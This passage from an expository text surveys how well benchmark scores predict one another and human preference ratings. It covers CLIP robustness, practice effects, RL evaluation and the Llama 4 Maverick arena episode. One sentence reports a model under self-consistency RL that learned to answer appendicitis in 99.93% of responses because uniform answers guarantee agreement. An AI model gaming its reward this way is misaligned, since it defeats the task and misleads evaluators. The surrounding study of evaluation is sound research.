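These fits use a transformed scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through raw accuracies can predict an impossible value, as Amin's line for science scores did. Miller and colleagues therefore replaced each accuracy *a* with its probit, Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 84%.

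The logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), does nearly the same job. With it, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, obtained this trend line:

logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

For a classifier with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the logit is 1.153 and the right-hand side is 0.574, which converts back to an accuracy of 64%. The fit had an R² of 0.996, equivalent to a correlation of 0.998. This is above even Kennaway's threshold of 0.99 for reliable predictions about individuals.

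Taori and colleagues used the line to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. They defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the unfamiliar pictures − β(accuracy on the familiar pictures)

where β is the trend line for standard models. In other words, ρ is the model's residual, its height above or below the line. In their example, one model scores 80% on familiar pictures and 75% on unfamiliar ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on unfamiliar pictures, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. If the unfamiliar pictures were ImageNetV2, the line would predict 69% and 82%, so the first model would have an effective robustness of +6 points and the second −6.

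High effective robustness doesn't by itself make a classifier useful. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing in random guesses can lift a classifier above the line. If the classifier that scores 76% on ImageNet and 64% on ImageNetV2 has half of its answers replaced with random guesses among 1,000 categories, its accuracies drop to about 38% and 32%. The line predicts 28% on ImageNetV2 for a model that scores 38% on ImageNet, so the classifier has gained 4 points of effective robustness while becoming much less accurate.

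Of the 204 classifiers, 86 used a method intended to make them more robust, such as training on deliberately distorted pictures. These methods gave little or no effective robustness on new collections of real photographs. Researchers had often judged such methods by artificial tests, which add noise or blur to existing pictures, but these tests were also poor proxies for robustness on real photographs. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool a classifier, the correlation was −0.05.

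Among the accurate classifiers, the main exceptions were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. A network trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the line for ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. But extra data didn't always help, since a network trained on 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line.

### CLIP leaves the line

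In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that departed much further from the trend. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model learned from pictures and the text that accompanied them on the internet. It had to pick which of 32,768 snippets of text belonged with each picture. The training data contained 400 million pairs of pictures and text. To use CLIP as a classifier, a person gives it the names of the categories in phrases such as "a photo of a dog", and it picks the phrase that fits the picture best. This is called zero-shot use, because the model needs no labelled examples from the test's collection.

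CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a classifier that scores about 76%, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost about 6 points, compared with about 12 for a typical ImageNet classifier, so it scored around 70% where the line predicts 64%. This effective robustness of 6 points is about three times that of the best earlier exception. OpenAI reported that, across several shifted versions of ImageNet, CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures.

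The trend line available in 2020 was based on dozens of models with very different designs, and their scatter around it was tiny. An evaluator could hardly have asked for a better line, but its prediction for CLIP was wrong by far more than that scatter.

A few months after CLIP came out, Miller and colleagues conjectured that the line predicts accuracy on unfamiliar pictures to within 1 percentage point for models trained in the standard way on the familiar collection. They already knew that other models could behave differently. When they tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures without further training, the points formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. CLIP was only slightly above the ordinary line in that test, so its large lead on ImageNet did not carry over to every pair of datasets.

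### The search for the cause

OpenAI suspected that ordinary classifiers do well on a benchmark partly by learning its peculiarities. To test this, it adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points but did not improve average accuracy on seven other datasets.

Andreassen and colleagues plotted CLIP against the ImageNetV2 trend line before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and the fine-tuned version was back on the line. At its ImageNet accuracy of about 85%, the line predicts 75% on ImageNetV2. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have raised CLIP's ImageNetV2 accuracy by about 5 points, whereas two standard classifiers with 76% and 85% on ImageNet would differ by about 11. A developer who used the trend line to predict the effect of fine-tuning would have overestimated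 CLIP's gain on ImageNetV2.

Most of their experiments used other models, which had first trained on a large collection of labelled pictures. They then continued the training on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, which is called fine-tuning, and tested the models after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose at first, peaked partway through, and then faded. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 (an earlier repeat of CIFAR-10), although some remained on ObjectNet and on a set of drawings and other renditions. Networks trained from scratch never had any effective robustness. Both accuracies rose while it faded, but accuracy on familiar pictures rose faster than the line would predict. The fading may also explain why earlier researchers, who looked mostly at finished models, found so few exceptions.

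A model can also depart far from the line without training on captions. Andreassen and colleagues took a model trained on Google's collection of labelled pictures, matched its categories to ImageNet's, and tested it without any ImageNet training. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the amount of training data, where the data came from, the use of captions in training, the wording of the category names, and the contrastive loss (the scoring rule that rewards the model for matching a picture to its own text). The amount of data was already an unlikely cause, because in earlier experiments training on random subsets of ImageNet had lowered accuracy without moving classifiers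 off the line.

To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original text posted with 463,622 of the ImageNet photographs. They then trained one set of models on pictures and captions, as CLIP had been, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both sets followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting from CLIP's trained language component raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures alone made little difference. Rewording the categories in over a hundred ways produced some gains in effective robustness, but only of the kind that random guessing produces.

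Changing the source of the training pictures did increase effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took 15 million captioned pictures from the photo site Flickr and trained a network on the pictures alone. They then taught it ImageNet's categories using crude labels, taken from captions that contained exactly one category name. This network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection, with full use of the captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both had clearly higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. Captions seem to have helped mainly by making it practical to train on such varied pictures, since nobody had to label them by hand.

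The experiments support the source of the data as the main cause, but they give weaker support to any particular property of that data. ImageNet and the Flickr collection differ in other ways besides diversity, which Fang and colleagues credit for the effect. The models they trained were also much less accurate than OpenAI's best. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) notes this limitation and calls it an open question which of CLIP's differences from ordinary models made it so robust.

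A simple mathematical model by Miller and colleagues helps to explain how so many classifiers could agree and still be a poor guide to CLIP. Suppose there are two categories, and the pictures in each form a round cloud of points with spread σ. In the unfamiliar pictures, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by α, their spread is multiplied by γ, and their centres also move by an amount β in some random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, the probits are related by

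probit(unfamiliar) = (α/γ) × probit(familiar) + (β/(γσ)) × c

where *c* measures how far the movement happens to line up with the direction the classifier relies on. It runs from −1 to 1. With many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. So *c* is near 0 for any classifier that has learned only from familiar pictures, and all such classifiers lie near one line with slope α/γ. A classifier that has learned from other pictures may have picked up something about the movement, which would make *c* positive and put it above the line.

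Adding a thousand more classifiers trained on familiar pictures would not reveal the effect of *c*, because *c* would be near 0 for all of them. Similarly, developers had varied the architecture, size, training method and much else in the ImageNet classifiers, but nearly all of the classifiers were trained on ImageNet in the final stage. The small scatter showed that these variations made little difference to the relation, but it gave no information about the effect of that final training on ImageNet.

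### Cases where the relation weakens or reverses

Even among models trained on the same data, the two accuracies don't always follow the line. Miller and colleagues found this with Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a classifier has to detect breast cancer. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The fit also depends on how the pictures are changed. When they added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures.

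Teney, Oh and colleagues found cases where higher accuracy on familiar pictures went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random starting point, and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added a method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features. With ordinary training methods, they also found inverse relations to some extent on four of five other datasets.

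This can happen when a clue is helpful in one collection and misleading in another. If cows usually stand on grass in familiar pictures and on sand in unfamiliar ones, relying on the background makes a classifier more accurate on the familiar pictures and less accurate on the unfamiliar ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also make the correlation negative.

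A small change to the earlier invented population shows why some studies could find a rising line and others a falling one. Let X = T + s and Y = T − s, where T is ability and s is reliance on the misleading clue. If T has a standard deviation of 3 and s of 1, the correlation between X and Y is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Among models of nearly equal ability, where T has a standard deviation of only 0.5, it is (0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 1) = −0.6. Comparing good models with bad ones hides the trade-off, which appears only among similar models or during the training of a single one. Teney and colleagues showed something close to this with their own data. The falling pattern disappeared when they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together.

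It is less clear how common such reversals are. A large 2022 study by Wenzel and colleagues found several patterns across datasets but no trade-off of this kind. Teney and colleagues reply that such studies covered too narrow a range of models to detect one, though they accept that the frequency is hard to estimate. They found reversals in most of their own datasets, but researchers use those datasets to study failures on unfamiliar data, so reversals may not be common elsewhere. Even so, an evaluator can't assume a positive relation without checking.

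### The same question for language models

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked which training choices change the relation between a language model's scores on different texts. They measured loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the correct text. For a benchmark question, this is the loss on the correct answer. Loss on one dataset (L_x) predicted loss on another (L_y) through a curve called a shifted power law:

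L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model with that pretraining data could reach on the two datasets, while K and κ set the curve's steepness and shape.

They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They changed one choice at a time, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve. Model size, the amount of text a model processes at once, and the settings of the training algorithm made almost no difference. Replacing the transformer, the usual design for language models, with the quite different Mamba also had little effect. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve substantially. This is consistent with the results of Fan and colleagues, whose nine data mixtures weakened or reversed the usual agreement between benchmarks.

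This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, because the experimenters themselves varied the things that might matter. But every checkpoint came from pretraining, so the results don't cover reasoning RL, which changes both the text a model learns from and what it gets rewarded for. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention other work in which an unusual pretraining method, gradually adding layers to the network, changed how loss translates into accuracy, so data is not the only thing that can affect that relationship.

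Four of the models, each with about 420 million parameters, show how large the effect of data can be. Two were trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text, and two on C4, a collection of web pages, with one transformer and one Mamba model in each pair. All four had almost the same loss, between 3.29 and 3.32, on a third collection of educational web pages. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Pile models had losses of about 4.5 and the C4 models 5.0 and 5.3. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the order was reversed, with losses of about 3.2 for the Pile models and 2.9 for the C4 models. Someone who knew only the loss on the educational pages would have expected all four to do equally well on each test.

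## Models trained for the kind of question on the test

Developers usually know which benchmarks people will use to judge a model, and they can choose its training text accordingly. If that text includes a benchmark's own questions, the model may remember the answers. Researchers call this contamination and agree that it spoils a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied a related practice that they don't consider cheating. A model trains on the test task if its training includes questions of the same type and format as the test's, even if none come from the test itself. This is similar to a student preparing for a multiple-choice exam with other multiple-choice papers.

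Developers can train a model for the kind of question on a test in many ways. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data (requests paired with good responses) to pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 compared mixtures of text by how well models trained on them did on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automatic method, in which a classifier selects the tenth of the pretraining text that most resembles benchmark examples.

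In the invented population, training on a test's format would raise u, the part of a score specific to that test. If only newer models get such training, a trend line fitted to older models may not apply to them.

### Older and newer base models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its pretraining, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it processed. For Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted

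A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, C is compute and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C reaches c_e, then rises at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, and ε is noise. So θ is the average advantage of the newer models over older ones with the same compute. They chose November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention practices like those above at around that time, and moving the date by a few months made little difference.

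The newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data for each test. The MMLU data was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and the GSM8K data was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the change came from the older models, some of which had scored no better than random guessing and now gained more than 10 points.

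Models trained with more compute still scored higher after the shared training, and the equation now accounted for 99% of the variance on MMLU, up from 94%. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the original gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further training for both groups reduced those gaps to 0.6 points.

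However, this method can't distinguish practice at a format from real learning. If the benefit of practice levels off, giving every model enough of it will remove the gap, whatever the practice taught. Training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems could well teach a model some mathematics. The GSM8K result therefore suggests that the newer models were ahead because of practice, but not that they lacked the extra skill.

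The evidence for MMLU is better because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of the questions. MMLU normally lists four answers with letters, and the model picks a letter. In a "cloze" test, the model sees only the question, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models' advantage was 6.8 points with letters but only 0.8 in the cloze version. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, normally use the cloze format, and there the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, since a model that had memorised the answers should have done better in both formats.

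The same MMLU score therefore meant different things for older and newer models. An older model's score partly reflected how poorly it handled lettered options. A newer model with the same compute scored about 7 points higher, although the cloze test gave little evidence that it had more knowledge. If an evaluator had fitted a trend line to the older models to predict cloze accuracy from the ordinary MMLU score, the line would have predicted too high a cloze accuracy for the newer models. In Lindley and Novick's terms, an older and a newer model with the same MMLU score were not exchangeable with respect to knowledge.

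Models also changed rank after the shared training, by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. One model moved 21 places on GSM8K. The Pythia models, whose pretraining text probably contained little practice with these kinds of questions, had scored no better than chance on either test. After the shared training, they followed about the same relation between compute and accuracy as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, so their original scores had provided almost no evidence of what they could learn to do.

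The adjustment worked less well on some other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage before shared training (points) | Size of the difference afterwards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning in several steps) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
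| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice data didn't match these tests well enough. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the shared training reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This supports their explanation, but some of the remaining difference could be real progress. They also had to assume that fine-tuning a finished model has about the same effect as practice during pretraining, because most developers don't publish their training data.

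### Training every model before the test

If unequal practice makes benchmark scores hard to compare, evaluators can give every model the same practice first. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, then tested each of the 1,464 resulting models on the same benchmark's test questions.

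Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 for the original models and 0.76 after training. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed, on average, on the order of 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after. By Kennaway's formula, this corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.73 to about 0.93. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, had a τ of only 0.55 before training, and 0.84 after.

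The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among the Qwen models alone. The table of scores was then close to rank one, meaning that each score was roughly the benchmark's average plus the product of one number for the model and one number for the benchmark. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to have come from differences in preparation. The component also followed pretraining compute, which we would expect in both the deep and the contingent world.

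To check whether the fine-tuning had created this agreement, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the original models predicted ordinary text, such as Wikipedia pages, from 2025, after the models' release. Among base models, rankings on this measure before any fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78, so the fine-tuning seems to have revealed differences that already existed. For models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51.

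The 86% and 93% come from models ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Such a wide range strengthens correlations, so agreement among models of similar ability could be much lower. The range can't explain the improvement, because the same models were tested before and after. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave anomalous results, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. Including them might have made the average improvement smaller.

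Zhang and colleagues measure what they call a model's potential, rather than its performance as released. LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard based on their method, compares choosing between models to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for the test and a stronger one who arrived unprepared. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data should probably choose the one with more potential. But most people use a model as released, and if it handles their kind of request badly, they gain nothing from its potential to learn. They may even prefer a model with less potential if it was trained for the work they want done.

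For these users, the relevant agreement between benchmarks is still 0.52. Training before testing raises that figure by changing the models, so it doesn't make the original scores better at predicting one another. Zhang and colleagues accept that direct testing is still useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. Some companies don't easily let outsiders fine-tune their models, so evaluators can only test the released versions.

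Measured potential also depends on the training. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that fine-tuning one small model on 1,000 examples from different sources changed its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by over 16 points. The paper instead proposes two stages of reinforcement learning. The first trains the model on a single question with a known answer. The second trains it on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer most of its attempts agree on. Without the first stage, one model in a medical test learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because always giving the same answer guarantees agreement.

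Having every model practise before the test nearly removed the advantage of many reasoning models. In the developers' published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further for reasoning beat the original by an average of 27 points, but almost none of that lead remained after practice. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, the gap on MATH500 fell from 49.4 points to 5.75. The base model's score rose from the published 0.6% to 40.5% after practice, so the published score can hardly have measured its mathematical ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead.

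The paper concludes that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But it gives the base models practice through reinforcement learning on mathematics, which may teach them more than a format. The results show only that a base model can catch up with little training and without worked answers.

### Training on the test questions themselves

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked how much a model gains if it can practise on the actual test questions. They took two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, that already followed instructions. They gave one copy of each model reasoning RL on a benchmark's training questions. Another copy, the "oracle", had the same training on the test questions. They defined the Oracle Performance Gap as

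OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

where P_oracle and P_train are the two copies' accuracies on the test questions. A model that memorised its training questions and learned nothing else should produce a large gap. The results for the larger model were:

| Benchmark | Before RL | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
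| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics from several sources) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (medical exam questions) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Training on the test questions made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with Llama-3-8B, with another reinforcement learning algorithm, and on three benchmarks outside mathematics.

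They conclude that a held-out test set (questions kept out of training) is no longer enough to measure generalization in these models. Such a test normally separates a model that remembers particular questions from one that has learned something more widely useful. But if practice on the training questions works as well as practice on the test questions, the two sets are nearly interchangeable for this kind of training. A high test score then shows that the learning carried over to more questions from the same collection, but it is little evidence of how the model would do on questions from elsewhere.

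On HeadQA, training on a tenth of the questions raised the larger model's accuracy from 52.2% to 72.9%, which is 21 of the 23 points it gained from the full set. The model probably became better at using what it already knew in this type of exam, since it seems unlikely to have learned so much medicine from so few questions.

But a good benchmark could also show a gap of zero, because a model that had learned to solve competition problems in general would do equally well on practised and new ones. The oracle is also a weak upper limit, since a model that had memorised the answers would have scored close to 100%. After up to five passes through the MATH test questions, the larger model still got 26% of them wrong, and the smaller one improved only from 62.2% to 64.6%. The gap may therefore be small mainly because models memorise few specific answers in this kind of training.

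Chen and colleagues contrast these results with supervised fine-tuning, where the gaps were much larger. On MATH, the larger model scored 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions. Both scores are below the 68.8% it had before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had damaged the model, and the gap between them is a poor guide to the gap to expect in an undamaged model.

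Trying the models on different questions is a better test of the conclusion. Chen and colleagues changed a rule in each problem, for example by defining speed as time divided by distance. The larger model often applied the usual rule anyway, and its accuracy was 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on ordinary problems. But the researchers don't report how the model did before reinforcement learning, so the training may not be the cause.

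They also sorted problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of each model on each level. At the hardest level, the larger model gained 12 points on problems it had practised on but only 2.5 on new ones. This suggests some memorisation, which an overall average would hide. The smaller model did the opposite, gaining 3 points on practised problems and 25 on new ones. Neither result is reliable, because scores on the new problems moved in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests there were only 40 problems per level.

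In the most relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues trained both models on 2,000 mathematics problems with similar wording and content, then tested them on five groups of 80 problems, ordered from most to least similar to the training problems. The larger model's gains over its untrained version were 7.25, 6.5, 5.0, 1.25 and −2.5 points. The smaller model's fell from 2.25 to −3.75. In a group of 80, a loss of 2.5 points is only two problems, so the training may not have done any harm. But both models' gains fell steadily as the problems became less similar, as one would expect if much of the learning was specific to familiar kinds of problem. A held-out test made up only of problems close to the training set would have shown the larger model improving by about 7 points, but not that the improvement disappeared on less similar problems.

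## Benchmark scores and human preference votes

In the cases so far, both measures were tests with correct answers. But people also ask language models for things with no single correct answer, such as a letter or advice, and judge the reply by whether they like it. Collecting many of these judgements is slow and expensive, so evaluators have used benchmark scores as a proxy.

### How votes become ratings

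The best-known source of these judgements is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a request and sees two answers side by side, without the models' names. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models wrote them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024.

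A simple win rate would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *m* a strength ξ_m and assumes that

P(*m* beats *m′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m))

A program finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, and the site converts them to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. That share is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 53% for a lead of 20. Each rating has a confidence interval. In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own.

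### A benchmark built to match the votes

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, estimated that rating one model this way would cost about $2,900 if each vote cost five cents. As a cheap substitute, they collected questions people had typed on the web and matched each to the most similar question in an existing benchmark, where the correct answer was known. The rank correlation with the arena was 0.93 for the resulting 4,000 questions and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard, a harder subset of 1,000. Ordinary benchmarks had lower correlations with the arena, at 0.78 for GSM8K, 0.50 for MATH, and 0.28 for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

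The correlation of 0.96 is across a very wide range of models. The arena ratings that Ni and colleagues list run from 927 for MPT-7B-Chat to 1287 for GPT-4o, and with that gap voters would choose GPT-4o 89% of the time. Thirteen of the rated models scored between 42 and 52 on MixEval-Hard, and the correlation among them in the same data is only about 0.64. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost the same MixEval-Hard scores (42.8 and 43.0), but their arena ratings were 1178 and 1102, so voters would prefer Haiku about 61% of the time.

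### Four models from one family

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, made a much more detailed comparison, but with very few models. They used the four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters), which all had the same kinds of training. Paid annotators compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5 on a seven-point scale, covering more than 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. The researchers correlated 160 benchmark scores with 55 human ratings, one for each kind of request. This gave 8,800 correlations, each computed from only the four models.

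They report that most benchmarks correlate strongly with human ratings and can serve as fast, cheap proxies for them. But ratings for safety, and for requests designed to draw out dishonest or harmful answers, tended to fall as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for language assistance (such as making a sentence friendlier) and open question answering had little relation to most benchmarks.

Two measures can easily have a high correlation across four models of increasing size. Suppose the models' benchmark scores, from the smallest model to the largest, are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their human ratings are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The correlation is 0.96, even though the scores rise by equal steps and the ratings double each time. With four evenly spaced benchmark scores, any set of human ratings that rises at least once and never falls will have a correlation of at least 0.77 with them. Larger Llama 2 models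 were generally better than smaller ones, so almost any two measures of quality would agree across the four.

Chance can also produce high correlations from so few points. If two measures are unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation computed from four independent models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. One in ten such correlations would be above 0.9 or below −0.9, or about 880 in a table of 8,800. The negative correlations for safety are therefore as uncertain as the positive ones elsewhere.

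Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for the whole table. But four models can't produce more than three, because once we subtract the average from four numbers, only three are free to vary. In another test, the researchers fitted an equation to three of the models and used it to predict the human ratings of the fourth. Most predictions were close, though the researchers warn that the small sample may limit how far the result applies to other models. The fourth model was always another Llama 2, so the study is reasonable evidence about what happens when Meta makes the same kind of model larger, but almost none about a model trained differently.

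### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. According to its announcement, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Maverick scored higher than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on benchmarks, and about as well as DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding. The announcement also gave an LMArena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which placed second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison first reported this as the released model's rank, then added a correction after noticing that the arena version was a different model.

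LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The differences in rating between models were often marginal, according to the same article, so the drop of thirty places may make the gap look larger than it was.

The experimental version gave expressive answers full of emojis, and users noticed that the released one did not, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it had experimented with many versions and that the experimental one was optimised for chat. Heise adds that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena replied that Meta should have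 made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed its policy, and by September 2025 it was limiting the leaderboard to generally available models.

Some people were misled simply because they applied one model's rating to another. But the episode also matters for trend lines that predict arena ratings from benchmark scores. The two versions shared a name and presumably most of their training, so someone using Maverick's published scores would have predicted the same rating for both, which could not have been right for both. Meta's announcement did not give the experimental version's benchmark scores, so we can't tell whether tuning for conversation left them unchanged.

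The arena tries to separate style from substance with style control, which has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(ln 10 × (r_A − r_B)/400 + γ·z)

Here r_A and r_B are the ratings, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and z measures how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. The coefficients γ measure how much each difference sways voters. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the arena's published values from 2024. The length coefficient is 0.249, so making an answer longer by one standard deviation of z helps as much as 43 extra rating points. The other three features are worth about 5 points or less. Style control does not cover emojis or tone, so it would not directly remove an advantage that came from them.

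### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also raise its rating by entering many variants and releasing the one with the highest rating, even if it trains none of them to please voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the arena let some companies test unreleased models privately. They counted 27 private models that Meta tested on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and 10 that Google tested. Meta's total was 43 including the separate vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the arena and tested four private variants for this study.

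Two of Cohere's entries were identical copies of one model, but they were rated 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had an interval of about plus or minus 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, as Arena said in its reply. A developer who could pick the higher of the two would still get a better rank by luck alone. Two variants of a larger model were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one variant.

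If several identical variants have ratings with a standard error of *s* points, luck will make the highest rating too high by an average of 0.56*s* for two variants, 1.54*s* for ten and 2.25*s* for fifty. With 3,000 votes, *s* is roughly 6 points, so the highest of fifty ratings would be about 14 points too high. Arena's own simulation gave about 11.

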